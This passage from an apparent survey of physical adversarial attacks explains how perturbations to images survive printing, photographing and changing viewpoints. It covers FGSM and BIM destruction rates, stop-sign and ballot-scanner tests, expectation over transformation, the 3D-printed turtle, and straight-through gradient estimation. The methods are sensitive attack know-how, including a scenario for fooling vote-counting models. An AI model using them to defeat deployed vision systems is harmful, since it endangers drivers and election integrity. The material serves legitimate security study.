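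Saving the image can cause such a disturbance. The optimiser treats pixels as continuous numbers, but an 8-bit file stores only whole brightness levels. Inception v3 takes 268,203 colour values as input, and an L2 distortion of 0.32 spread evenly over them would change each by about a sixth of a level, which rounding would erase. Carlini and Wagner therefore round the image and, if this weakens the attack, adjust one pixel value at a time until the attack works again. This repair never failed in their tests. FGSM rarely needs it at an epsilon of 0.1, where each pixel moves by about 25 levels.

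Saving the image to a file rounds each pixel value by up to half a level, but the attacker can check the file and repair it before using it. Printing and photographing the image change the values again, at some pixels by far more than half a level. A change that is only just large enough to flip the label in the file is unlikely to still work after both.

Raising κ helps the attack withstand disturbances but requires a larger change. In the example with one adjustable pixel, a change of 0.3 brings the target level with its rival, and a change of 0.8 gives it a lead of 5. The second change is about 2.7 times as large, but the target remains the top class after any disturbance that narrows its lead by less than 5. Digital attacks seldom need this protection, and *DASH* (2025), which combines several attacks into one, notes that κ is usually 0.

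Carlini and Wagner tested the effect of κ by transferring images between two MNIST networks, each trained on half the data. The success rate rose steadily as κ increased from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. Transfer from an ordinary network to a distilled one needed a κ of 40 to reach the same rate. They could therefore defeat distillation without using the distilled network's gradients.

Even a large κ measures the lead on only one network and for one version of the image. Viewing a print from the side or in poor light may reduce the lead by more than the attacker allowed for. Later physical attacks, such as the ShapeShifter attack on stop-sign detectors and the road-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, still balance the size of the change against a misclassification term, but they average that term over many views. This technique is called expectation over transformation.

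## Printed photographs: the first physical test of FGSM and BIM

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues tested whether digital attacks still work after the images are printed and photographed. They printed adversarial images, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the photographs to Inception v3, the network whose gradients they had used to make the images. They did not adapt the attacks to printing. Earlier, less systematic experiments had shown that photographs of synthetic images with no true class could fool a network, but nobody had measured how often photographs of slightly altered ordinary pictures would.

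### The set-up

The experiment compared FGSM, BIM and the iterative least-likely-class method, with changes to each pixel limited to 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness levels. The experimenters used an office printer to print several pairs of clean and adversarial pictures on each sheet, with a QR code in every corner. Software found the codes in the phone's photograph, corrected the perspective and cut out each picture at its original size. The experimenters discarded any photograph in which the software could not read every code, which usually removed 3% to 6% of the images and never more than 10%.

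They took the photographs by hand in normal indoor light, with the phone pointing roughly straight at the page. They left the angle, distance and lighting uncontrolled to see whether small variations would destroy a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values. They did not seek out extreme conditions.

Each combination of attack and budget had two sets of 102 images. The first set was selected at random to show how well an attack works on pictures the attacker did not choose. The second, prefiltered set contained only images that the network classified correctly when clean and misclassified after the attack, with the correct class outside its top five predictions and a probability of at least 0.8 for its top prediction. This set imitates an attacker who can run the model beforehand and print only the most promising images.

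### The destruction rate

To measure how much of an attack is lost in printing and photographing, Kurakin and colleagues defined the destruction rate. Let C be 1 if the network labels an image correctly and 0 if it does not, and let T be any transformation, such as printing and photographing. For clean images x and adversarial images x′, the rate is

d = Σ C(x) · (1 − C(x′)) · C(T(x′)) / Σ C(x) · (1 − C(x′))

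The denominator is the number of images on which the attack worked in digital form, and the numerator is the number of those that the network labels correctly again after the transformation. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 clean images correctly and the attack fools it on 50 of those 80. If the network labels 10 of those 50 correctly once they are printed and photographed, the destruction rate is 10/50, or 20%.

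The destruction rate counts an image that moves from one wrong class to another as a surviving attack, so it doesn't show whether a targeted attack still reaches its target. It also doesn't separate errors caused by the attack from errors caused by the camera. Photographs too dark to show anything would give a destruction rate near zero, because the network would rarely recover the correct label. Photographs of the clean images are therefore an essential control.

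### Results on random images

These are the top-1 accuracies at a budget of 16 levels, with the destruction rate in the last column:

| Attack | Clean file | Adversarial file | Clean photo | Adversarial photo | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.3% | 36.3% | 79.8% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| BIM | 81.4% | 28.4% | 72.9% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 79.4% | 1.0% | 71.1% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

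The least-likely-class method was by far the strongest attack in digital form but the weakest in the photographs. Photographing the FGSM images undid an eighth of the attacks, but it also caused about as many new mistakes on images the network had still classified correctly after the attack, so the network's accuracy hardly changed.

Subtracting the accuracy on adversarial photographs from the accuracy on clean ones removes most of the errors caused by the camera itself. By this measure, FGSM lowered accuracy by 43 percentage points, BIM by 24 and the least-likely-class method by 11. On the digital files, the drops were 49, 53 and 78 points. FGSM therefore kept nearly nine tenths of its effect in the photographs, BIM less than half and the least-likely-class method about a seventh.

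FGSM was less effective when measured by top-5 accuracy. The correct class was among the network's top five predictions for 67.7% of the FGSM photographs, compared with 91.9% of the clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that an attacker using FGSM at this budget could expect to change the top label on about two thirds of images and push the correct class out of the top five on about one third. These figures include the 20% of clean photographs that the network misclassified without any attack.

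### Why the stronger attacks lost more

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that printing and photographing an image destroys the subtler perturbations of the iterative methods more easily than those of FGSM. This may be because the iterative perturbations are also smaller overall.

The size of the perturbation clearly matters. As the budget fell from 16 to 2, the destruction rate for FGSM on random images rose from 12.5% to 61.1%. But size can't be the whole explanation. FGSM with a budget of 2 levels lowered accuracy on photographs by 11 points, about as much as the least-likely-class method did with a budget of 16. The least-likely-class perturbation was probably larger, since that attack takes 20 steps of one level each, so its pattern must also have been more fragile.

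The prefiltered images show this fragility more clearly. The table gives the destruction rates for random and prefiltered images, in that order:

| Attack | ε = 16 | ε = 8 | ε = 4 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12.5%, 5.1% | 33.3%, 14.6% | 46.7%, 32.4% | 61.1%, 49.5% |
| BIM | 40.4%, 60.0% | 52.1%, 64.7% | 52.4%, 77.5% | 71.7%, 80.8% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 72.2%, 87.5% | 86.3%, 88.9% | 90.3%, 91.9% | 82.1%, 93.1% |

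Choosing images on which the attack had worked with high confidence made FGSM more likely to succeed after printing and photographing, but made the iterative attacks more likely to fail. Kurakin and colleagues inferred that iterative methods often reach high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations" between pixels, which are destroyed when the print is photographed. A wide margin in the network's output, whether from Carlini and Wagner's κ or from taking more steps, is therefore a poor guide to whether a printed image will still fool the network.

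They were also surprised that the iterative attacks caused fewer errors overall on the prefiltered photographs than on the random ones. Part of this difference arises because the random set includes pictures that the network gets wrong even without an attack. When the errors on clean photographs are subtracted, BIM added slightly more errors on the prefiltered set (33 points against 24). The higher destruction rates are harder to explain this way, because they exclude images that the network misclassified before the attack.

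The camera acts much like a change of model. Kurakin and colleagues described their images as transferring from Inception to "the union of the camera and Inception". The ranking also matches their finding that FGSM images transfer better between networks than BIM images.

Wang, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples*, attribute the fragility to the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described. They say that FGSM, PGD and CW all work mainly by altering such features, which differ from one model to the next. As evidence, they mapped the parts of a picture of a black swan that most influenced a network's prediction. Adding random noise shifted the most influential parts from the texture of the feathers to the neck, head and beak, which remained the most influential in photographs taken from several distances and angles. This shows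 which features a network can still use in a photograph, but not why FGSM survives better than BIM. Their own attack covers the robust features of the original image with robust features of the target class.

FGSM is not always the most robust attack. In *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* (2018), it was the least robust of four attacks under simulated transformations. After JPEG compression, the network still chose the intended class for 52.3% of FGSM's images, compared with 76% for the attack that the paper proposes. The other two attacks were L-BFGS and JSMA, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. The paper attributes FGSM's result to the way it spreads small changes over the whole image. However, the comparison did not include BIM, and requiring the intended class is a stricter test than the destruction rate. The 2016 result is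 best read as a comparison between one large sign step and many small ones.

### Blur, noise, JPEG and brightness

Printing and photographing change an image in several ways at once. To study these effects separately, Kurakin and colleagues applied five simpler transformations by computer to 1,000 ImageNet images, with the attack allowed to change each pixel value by up to 16 levels.

Changes in brightness and contrast had little effect on the attacks, undoing less than 5% of FGSM and BIM successes and less than 20% of those of the least-likely-class method. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression undid far more, with destruction rates of up to 80% or 90% for the iterative methods. No transformation undid every attack, and the three methods ranked in the same order of robustness as in the photographs.

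A small example shows why blur and brightness affect an attack so differently. Suppose an attack changes four neighbouring pixels by +16, −16, +16 and −16. Brightening the picture by 10 levels adds 10 to all four and leaves the differences between them intact. Raising the contrast by a tenth enlarges the changes to 17.6. But a blur that averages neighbouring pixels in pairs cancels the pattern completely. The same blur would preserve a change of +16 to all four pixels. Lighting that is slightly too bright or too dim should therefore matter less than poor focus, as long as it doesn't push pixels to pure black or white.

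JPEG compression works partly like blur, because it stores fine detail less accurately than coarse shapes. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that both formats restored accuracy on FGSM and BIM images, mainly by suppressing fine detail. JPEG2000, a later format, did better at high compression.

Such results made compression look like an easy defence. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) had proposed the idea after noting that most image datasets consist of JPEG files. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), compression reversed much of the accuracy loss from FGSM but was far from an effective defence alone. Strong compression also lowers the network's accuracy on clean images, while mild compression often leaves the perturbation in place.

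The larger problem is that these experiments test attacks computed without taking the transformation into account. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) found that JPEG and blur considerably weakened an iterative attack on a network that labels every pixel, but notes that its results have this limitation. An attacker who includes the compression in the gradient computation can do much better. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested an earlier claim that compressing an image repeatedly gives more protection, and found that the apparent gain came mainly from gradient masking, since perturbations computed with PGD through a single round of compression also defeated the repeated version.

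An attacker may not need to know the exact transformation either. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) averaged each gradient over 20 copies of the image with different random noise. The resulting images withstood noise and also had lower destruction rates under rotation, blur and JPEG compression, which the attack had never simulated.

### One model, one kind of photograph

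The 2016 test covered 24 combinations of attack, budget and image set, but each destruction rate is based on few images. The 12.5% rate for FGSM corresponds to about 6 of roughly 50 successful attacks, so the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 25%. The gap between FGSM and BIM at this budget is too large to be due to chance. Smaller differences, such as the dip in the least-likely-class rate at a budget of 2, are probably due to chance.

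The conditions also favoured the attacker. The camera faced the page, the light was ordinary and software used the QR codes to align the picture almost exactly with the original file. The attacker controlled the entire picture, including the background. Jan, Messou and colleagues (2019) add in *Connecting the Digital and Physical World* that the test measured only untargeted success, which is easier to achieve. However, the attacks made no allowance for printing, so Kurakin and colleagues regarded the success rates as a lower bound on what a specialised attack could achieve.

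All the measurements used one network whose weights the attacker knew. Kurakin and colleagues also pointed a phone app running a different classifier at some of their prints. The app recognised a washing machine in the clean picture but mislabelled the adversarial versions. They gave no success rate, so this shows only that a black-box physical attack was possible. Ten years later, *AdvScene* (2026) still describes the evaluation of physical attacks as limited.

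*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) fills part of this gap by comparing six models on the same printer. It trained the models to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. The assumed attacker has compromised the company that prints the ballots and wants an empty-looking bubble to register as a mark. The models were common types, not copies of the software in any real voting machine.

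The attack was Auto-PGD with a margin between logits as its loss. Cross-entropy had failed on some of the undefended networks even in digital attacks. On one training image the two logits were about 49 and −49, and the cross-entropy gradient vanished, as it had under defensive distillation.

The experimenters printed 500 empty bubbles on a laser printer and scanned them. This is the share that each model still classified correctly:

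| Model | File, ε = 16/255 | Clean print | Print, ε = 8/255 | Print, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (linear) | 0% | 84.8% | 22.6% | 0% |
| Three-layer convolutional network | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20 | 0% | 99.4% | 98.4% | 96.2% |
| Twins (vision transformer) | 0% | 100% | 84.2% | 84.4% |
| CaiT (vision transformer) | 0% | 100% | 97.4% | 13.6% |

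In digital form, the attack defeated all six models at a budget of 16/255. After printing, it still defeated the linear model completely but failed completely against two of the convolutional networks. Robustness to the digital images did not predict robustness to the prints. For example, Twins had almost no resistance to the digital attack at 4/255, but it classified 84% of the prints correctly at budgets from 4/255 to 64/255.

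Ballot bubbles were harder to attack than the 2016 photographs. Each is a grey image of only 40 by 50 pixels, and a black-and-white laser printer has to imitate the grey with black dots. The prints were so dark and noisy that the models misclassified more than a tenth of the unperturbed ones until the experimenters added a network to remove noise before classification. The attack did not account for this denoiser, which probably also removed some of the perturbation, so an attacker who knew about it might succeed more often.

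Even a low success rate could matter in an election, because the attacker can print the same pattern on every ballot. *Busting the Paper Ballot* calculates that a 10% success rate could reverse the result of a two-candidate race with a 2% margin if 12% of voters left that race blank. The calculation assumes that every ballot carries the pattern and that 30% of voters whose ballots appear to contain two votes submit them anyway.

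### Including the printer and camera in the attack

Gradient attacks need a derivative for every operation between the pixels they control and the loss, but a printer and a camera don't provide one as a neural network does. An attacker can replace the printer and camera with a simulation, measure their output directly, or combine the two approaches.

Jan and colleagues printed and photographed 200 ImageNet pictures, then used the pairs of originals and photographs to train an image-generating network that simulates how a digital image looks after being printed and photographed. The attack computes its perturbation on the simulated photograph, with random changes of viewpoint, and adds it to that simulated photograph instead of the original file.

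They started from an imitation photograph because an image seems to lose most of its detail the first time through the printer and camera. When they put 30 pictures through four rounds of printing and photographing, structural similarity to the original (where 1 means identical) fell to 0.69, 0.54, 0.49 and then 0.42. The mean squared error fits this pattern less well, since it rose almost as much in the third round as in the first. After one round it was 1,789, equivalent to a typical error of 42 brightness levels per pixel value. The camera's distortion was much larger than the perturbations of at most 16 levels that had survived it in 2016, which suggests that the kind of distortion matters more than its size.

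In a test with 102 pictures and more than 3,000 photographs, they report that their method beat targeted BIM and two attacks designed for physical use by a large margin, including from different viewing angles. The simulation was rough. With 200 training pairs, its output had a structural similarity of about 0.45 to the real photographs, while the unprocessed files scored 0.69 in the separate test with 30 pictures. The scores come from different images and may not be comparable, but they raise the possibility that the method works for some reason other than accurately simulating the printer and camera.

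Biton and colleagues did not use simulation. They had found that printing and photographing a patch changed 99% of its pixels, so they projected the patch onto the object instead, photographed the scene, updated the patch and projected it again. In one example, a detector's confidence in a cup stayed at 1.0 with a printed patch, but the detector missed the cup with a projected one. The attacker needs a clear line of sight to a stationary object with a suitable, preferably light-colored, surface. The projected patches also changed the image more than the printed ones did.

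The straight-through estimator combines real output with an invented derivative. On the forward pass, the attacker applies the exact distortion, such as printing and photographing, and feeds the result to the network. On the backward pass, they pretend that the distortion changed nothing and apply the gradient measured at the photograph directly to the pixels of the file. For BIM, if pₖ is the photograph of the printed image xₖ, the step becomes

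xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₚJ(pₖ, y)))

Ordinary BIM would compute the gradient at xₖ, an image that the network never sees in a physical attack.

Suppose a printer can reproduce grey only in steps of 10 levels. A pixel of 100 in the file still prints as 100 when the attacker raises it to 102 or 104, and prints as 110 once the file value passes 105. The true derivative of this staircase is zero almost everywhere, so an exact gradient would never move the pixel. The estimator treats the staircase as a straight line with a slope of 1. If brightening the pixel in the photograph would raise the loss, the attack keeps brightening it in the file until the print changes. A sign attack needs only the correct sign, so the estimated gradient can be the wrong size. For example, if the camera halves the contrast, the estimated gradient is twice the true one but has the same sign.

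This estimator was used in the 2024 printed-photograph experiment, where changes of 4/255 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations lost their effect when printed in that experiment, which seems to contradict the 2016 test, where FGSM survived printing. Perturbation size explains some of the difference. At 4/255 in the 2016 test, FGSM applied to randomly chosen images lowered accuracy on photographs by only about 20 points (from 72.5% to 52.9%), and the least-likely-class method lowered it by one point. The target network, the printer and the way the software crops the photograph could explain the rest. The ballot results show that changing the network while keeping the same printer and scanner can turn complete success into complete failure.

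Accurate cropping matters even more once the attack relies on the estimator, which assumes each pixel of the photograph corresponds to the same pixel of the file. If the crop is off by one pixel, the attack applies each gradient to a neighbouring pixel, which may need to change in the opposite direction. The 2024 set-up therefore needed exact alignment, which is possible with a fixed camera in front of a flat print. When the camera moves around an object, however, the correspondence between pixels changes with every view.

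## A 3D-printed turtle: optimising over many views

A camera on a moving car records a road sign at a different size and from a slightly different angle in every frame. The first print experiments did not test these changes, because the experimenters photographed each page from close by and roughly head-on. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) argued that the standard digital attacks would rarely keep working as the camera moved.

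### Stop signs at two distances

They took 180 photographs of stop signs from the passenger window of a car. They cropped the first 100 to the sign and attacked them with FGSM, BIM and L-BFGS, using the gradients of YOLO, an object detector. To give the attacks a good chance, they set FGSM's epsilon to 51 brightness levels, about three times the largest budget in the 2016 print test. They then printed the attacked images on office paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints were much smaller than real signs, these distances correspond to a few metres on a road.

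The table shows how many of the printed signs YOLO detected, followed by the destruction rates.

| Printed signs | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65% | 28% | – | – |
| FGSM | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| BIM | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |

YOLO missed 72% of the clean prints at 1.5 metres, so the detection rates at that distance are a poor measure of the attacks. The destruction rates are more useful because they match a count of only the signs whose clean print YOLO detected at the same distance, 65 at 0.5 metres and 28 at 1.5 metres. By that count, BIM hid 44 of the 65 signs at 0.5 metres but only 4 of the 28 at 1.5 metres.

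Distance did not always weaken an attack. Lu and colleagues also used a road-sign classifier to compute perturbations for 30 signs, and tested the printed signs with YOLO too. FGSM hid 6 of 20 signs from YOLO at 0.5 metres and 7 of 9 at 1.5 metres. The researchers suggested that attacking the classifier had produced coarser patterns, which a camera can still record from further away. Nine signs are too few to settle this, but the result fits their more careful claim that a perturbation works best at one distance and loses its effect at others.

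For a more realistic test, they attached poster-sized prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times, running YOLO on two frames per second. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. It once labelled a sign as a sports ball in two frames, which they attributed to low resolution and ordinary detection errors. They argued that a car could ignore such mistakes by majority vote over recent frames. Their evidence on viewing angle was weaker. In the laboratory, YOLO labelled one print, held about 20 centimetres from the camera, as a "toilet" from one angle and as a stop sign from all the others.

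None of these attacks accounted for distance or angle when computing the perturbation. The loss for the detector was also crude, since it pushed all of YOLO's outputs, including the box coordinates, towards the same tiny value. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that this wasted effort on irrelevant outputs. Their experiment therefore shows that patterns designed for one fixed image fail when the view changes, but not whether some other pattern could work from most viewpoints. They raised that question themselves, and wrote that adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact" if nobody could make such a pattern.

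### Putting the views inside the optimisation

In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues made adversarial patterns with a method they called expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker chooses a distribution of views in advance and looks for one perturbation that works well on average across that distribution.

Let v be one view, including its angle, lighting and noise, and let v(x) be the image that reaches the network when the camera records x from that view. For a target class t, the attacker solves:

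maximise over x′ the average over v of [ log P(t | v(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(v(x′)) − LAB(v(x))‖₂ ]

The first term is the log-probability of the target class, or the negative of the targeted cross-entropy loss. The second term penalises the size of the change, and a larger λ keeps the change smaller. LAB encodes colours so that the distance between two of them roughly matches how different they look to a person.

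The penalty compares the two images after the transformation, whereas the digital attacks compare the files themselves. This matters most when x is a texture, the flat picture that a graphics program wraps around a 3D object. A change on the underside of the object then adds to the penalty only in views that show the underside, and if a large patch of texture shrinks to a few pixels in a view, only those pixels count towards the penalty.

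Nobody can calculate the average over every possible view, so the attacker estimates its gradient from a random sample. If F(v, x′) is the expression in brackets and the attacker draws N views, the estimate is

(1/N) · [ ∇F(v₁, x′) + ∇F(v₂, x′) + … + ∇F(v_N, x′) ]

with every gradient taken with respect to the pixels of x′. One step of the attack works as follows:

1. Draw N random views and apply each of them to the current x′.
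2. Run the network on the N resulting images.
3. Backpropagate through the network to the pixels of each image, then through the view itself to the pixels of x′.
4. Average the N gradients, move x′ in that direction and clip it to the valid range.

The next step draws new views, so over a long run the attack meets many more than N of them.

Most of this method comes from the digital attacks. It uses the same input gradient as FGSM and the same repeated steps with clipping as PGD. Athalye and colleagues credit Carlini and Wagner for the relaxed objective, which replaces a hard limit on distance with a penalty, but they use the log-probability instead of the margin between logits that Carlini and Wagner preferred. If the distribution contained only one view that left the image unchanged, EOT would reduce to an ordinary targeted attack on an image file.

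In a small example of this averaging, an attacker can repaint two texture pixels on an object that a camera may record from the front or the side. Each brightness level added to the first pixel raises the target's log-probability by 0.08 in the front view but lowers it by 0.08 in the side view. Each level added to the second pixel raises it by 0.06 in both views.

An attacker who considers only the front view follows the gradient (0.08, 0.06). A step of L2 length 10 shifts the pixels by +8 and +6, which raises the log-probability by 1.0 from the front but lowers it by 0.28 from the side. The average of the two gradients is (0, 0.06). A step of the same length along this average leaves the first pixel unchanged and brightens the second by 10, which raises the log-probability by 0.6 in each view.

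The attacker accepts a weaker effect from the front to get an effect from both sides. The step would need to be about 1.7 times as long to gain 1.0 in each view, if the loss stayed linear over that distance.

### Rendering as a transformation

For flat images, Athalye and colleagues sampled random scaling, rotation of up to 22.5 degrees in either direction, shifts in position, small brightness changes and random noise. For 3D objects, each transformation rendered the textured object in a new pose. The object could have any orientation and a background of any single colour, while its position and distance from the camera varied slightly.

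Step 3 needs a derivative for the rendering, which ordinary graphics software does not provide. But once the pose and lighting are fixed, simple rendering is linear in the texture:

v(x) = Mx + b

Each row of the matrix M corresponds to one pixel of the rendered image and lists how much each texture pixel contributes to it. The vector b holds everything that does not depend on the texture, such as the background. If an image pixel lies halfway across the border between two texture pixels and is rendered at 80% brightness, its row has a weight of 0.4 for each. During backpropagation, a gradient of 0.5 at that image pixel adds 0.2 to the gradients of both texture pixels.

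Renderers already work out which point of the texture appears at each point on the screen. Athalye and colleagues modified one to return this information, then recomputed M and b for every pose.

A texture pixel on the far side of the object doesn't affect the image, so its gradient in that view is zero. Optimising a texture to work from every angle therefore requires views from all sides. In *UNDREAM*, Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025) optimised a sphere's texture for the views from their camera, and only the part facing the camera changed much.

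For the printed objects, Athalye and colleagues added camera noise and much larger changes in lighting, from half to double the original brightness. The 3D printer's colours were also inaccurate and varied from one print to the next, so they could not have relied on a table of measured corrections. They instead treated the printer's error as another random transformation, which multiplied each colour channel by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3 and then added or subtracted up to 0.15. A red value of 0.5 on the 0 to 1 scale could come out anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. This is a crude model of a printer, and they expected that a more accurate one would have allowed smaller perturbations.

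### From simulated objects to a turtle and a baseball

The attackers targeted Inception v3 throughout and knew its weights. They chose each target class at random and counted how often the network predicted that class.

The test on flat images used 1,000 altered ImageNet photographs, each evaluated under 1,000 random transformations. The network chose the target class 96.4% of the time on average and the correct class 0.9% of the time. It classified the unaltered photographs correctly 70.0% of the time under the same transformations.

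The 3D test used ten models, including a barrel, a dog, a sofa and a taxi, each with 20 different target classes, for a total of 200 textures. Over 100 random poses per texture, the network classified the object as the target 83.4% of the time and correctly 1.1% of the time. The success rate varied widely between textures, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points compared with 4.4 for the flat images, and a minority of textures did much worse than the average.

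The network misclassified the unaltered 3D models in almost a third of poses, so counting every mistake would have overstated the attack's success. It classified unaltered models as the target class only 0.01% of the time, so such errors explain almost none of the 83.4% success rate.

They then had two objects printed in colour, a turtle with the target "rifle" and a baseball with the target "espresso". They photographed each of them 100 times while walking around it and moving it up and down. The network had classified the unaltered prints correctly in every photograph. These are the counts for the altered ones:

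| Object | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82 | 16 | 2 |
| Baseball | 59 | 31 | 10 |

Many of the photographs in the middle column received labels close to the target. After "rifle", the most common labels for the turtle were "revolver" and "holster", and the baseball was often labelled "coffee" or "bakery". If any wrong label counts as a success, the attack succeeded in 98 photographs of the turtle and 90 of the baseball.

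The difference between the two objects is too large to attribute to the number of photographs, but two objects are a small sample, and the viewpoints were not chosen at random, as Athalye and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment is strong evidence that such adversarial objects exist, but much weaker evidence of how often the attack would work for an arbitrary object and target.

The turtle is also an incomplete answer to Lu and colleagues. It fooled the network from most angles and under very different lighting, but the attackers optimised it for camera distances between 2.5 and 3.0 in the renderer's units. The largest distance is only 1.2 times the smallest, whereas the two distances in the stop-sign test differed by a factor of three. In addition, the network was a classifier, whereas a detector such as YOLO has to find the object in the scene first.

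*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), a follow-up to the stop-sign experiment, relied on this second difference. A detector does not place its boxes very accurately, so a pattern has to survive shifts of the box as well as changes in scale, angle and light. The follow-up found no evidence that such patterns existed. About two months later, in December, three of the four researchers behind the original objection published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), which describes physical objects that fooled YOLO and another standard detector, Faster R-CNN, though only with large perturbations.

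### Larger changes and more computation

A perturbation that has to work in more views generally has to be larger, as in the two-pixel example. Athalye and colleagues found that a perturbation could be smaller if it only had to resist rotation of up to 30 degrees than if it had to resist rotation, shifts and scaling together. The 3D objects needed changes about 100 times larger than the flat images did, by their measure of average distance per pixel. Some altered images were indistinguishable from the originals, and others had visible patterns but still showed a recognisable object.

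Each sampled view also needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. With batches of 40 views, as in the 3D experiments, ten steps would take 400 such passes, compared with ten for BIM. Rendering also took a lot of computation, so Athalye and colleagues reused up to 80% of the views from the previous step and rendered at least eight new ones.

*The Outline of Deception* (2025), an attack on traffic signs, uses only four samples per step, because more samples make the patch more robust but increase the computation in proportion. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) uses EOT to mark pictures so that a search system can find altered copies. Averaging over eight versions of the picture raised the time from 40 to 870 milliseconds, but raised the average success of the search only from 0.75 to 0.76.

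The benefit of extra samples depends on the task. *DRIFT* (2025) measured it digitally, on a defence that includes random transformations. EOT is well suited to attacking such defences because it averages over their random choices. At a perturbation budget of 1/255, going from 5 to 10 samples per step lowered the defended network's accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, and going from 10 to 20 lowered it by only another 1.1. At 8/255, going from 10 to 20 still lowered it by 6.3 points. An evaluation with too few samples can therefore make a random defence look stronger than it is.

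A very wide distribution can defeat the attack. Athalye and colleagues give the extreme case of a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, which no perturbation can survive. Even with a much less extreme distribution, the attack may fail to converge. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) therefore models only effects whose ranges it can justify, such as perspective changes of up to 35 degrees. Narrowing the distribution makes the problem easier but leaves out conditions the object will meet.

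### Views the attacker did not sample

Athalye and colleagues state that EOT doesn't guarantee an attack will work from views outside the chosen distribution. For the turtle, their rough approximation of printing, light and camera was close enough to the real conditions. Recent work suggests that such approximations often aren't close enough, and that an attack that works well on average can still fail from some views.

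Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, examine the effect of averaging over views for patterns on cars. An attack that succeeds every time in four views and never in a fifth has the same 80% average as one that succeeds 80% of the time in all five, so the EOT objective does not favour the second. Lou and colleagues mapped the results of three earlier EOT-based attacks and found that all three failed at similar combinations of angle and height. They argue that these views are hard because of the car's shape and the parts that the pattern does not cover. They also argue that gradients from the easy views dominate early in the optimisation, and the pattern settles before it works in the hard ones.

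To fix this, Lou and colleagues sample hard views more often. The attack keeps a running score of the loss in each group of views, and a softmax over the scores gives the probability of drawing each group next. With scores of 1, 1 and 3, the third group receives about 79% of the draws instead of 33%. Lou and colleagues show that sampling in proportion to the exponential of the current losses is equivalent to minimising a smooth upper bound on the worst loss. The running scores lag behind the current losses, so the equivalence is only approximate.

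The method reduced detectors' average precision, a standard accuracy score, by 6.6 percentage points more than the best earlier attack in simulation, and by 6.1 points more on a toy car. The system also includes a more realistic renderer, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the sampling. The worst view it guards against is the worst one in the simulation, which may differ from the worst one in the real world.

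*AdvScene* measured how far a common kind of simulation departs from reality. Its experimenters attached printed patches to seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 300 photographs of each. For every photograph they estimated the position of the camera, then predicted the result in two ways. One method warped the flat patch to fit the view and pasted it into the picture, as many EOT implementations do. The other embedded the patch in a 3D reconstruction of the real scene. The table gives the success rate of the attack in some of the groups of views:

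| Distance | Viewing angle | Photographs | Flat overlay | Reconstructed scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| All views | | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

The flat overlay's overall error looks tolerable only because its individual errors partly cancel. It predicted too much success in close views from the side and too little from further away. *AdvScene* attributes the worst error to the overlay keeping the patch legible at angles where a real surface would squash or hide it. This is plausible but cannot fully explain the error, because the attack had a high success rate at the same steep angles in photographs taken from one to three metres. Each group mixes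 several objects, and the mix may differ between distances. The reconstruction was much more accurate up close but overestimated the attack's success beyond three metres.

In further tests inside reconstructed scenes, sampling views with realistic geometry widened the range of positions from which a patch worked. Penalties that make patches smoother or easier to print had little effect on that range. This supports rendering the object in 3D for every view, as the attackers did with the turtle.

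### Closing the gap between simulation and photograph

Lighting and materials also cause errors. Phute and colleagues show that patches optimised outside a realistic driving simulator lose much of their effect once the simulator applies its own light and surface properties. Such simulators do not provide gradients, so the researchers use two programs. They compute the network's loss from an image that the realistic simulator renders with the current texture, then use a simpler renderer with the same geometry to carry the gradient back to the texture. This resembles the straight-through estimator for printed images. In tests on a detector, the method reduced classification accuracy from 100% to 9.5%, but the tests took place only inside the simulator and set no limit on the size of the change.

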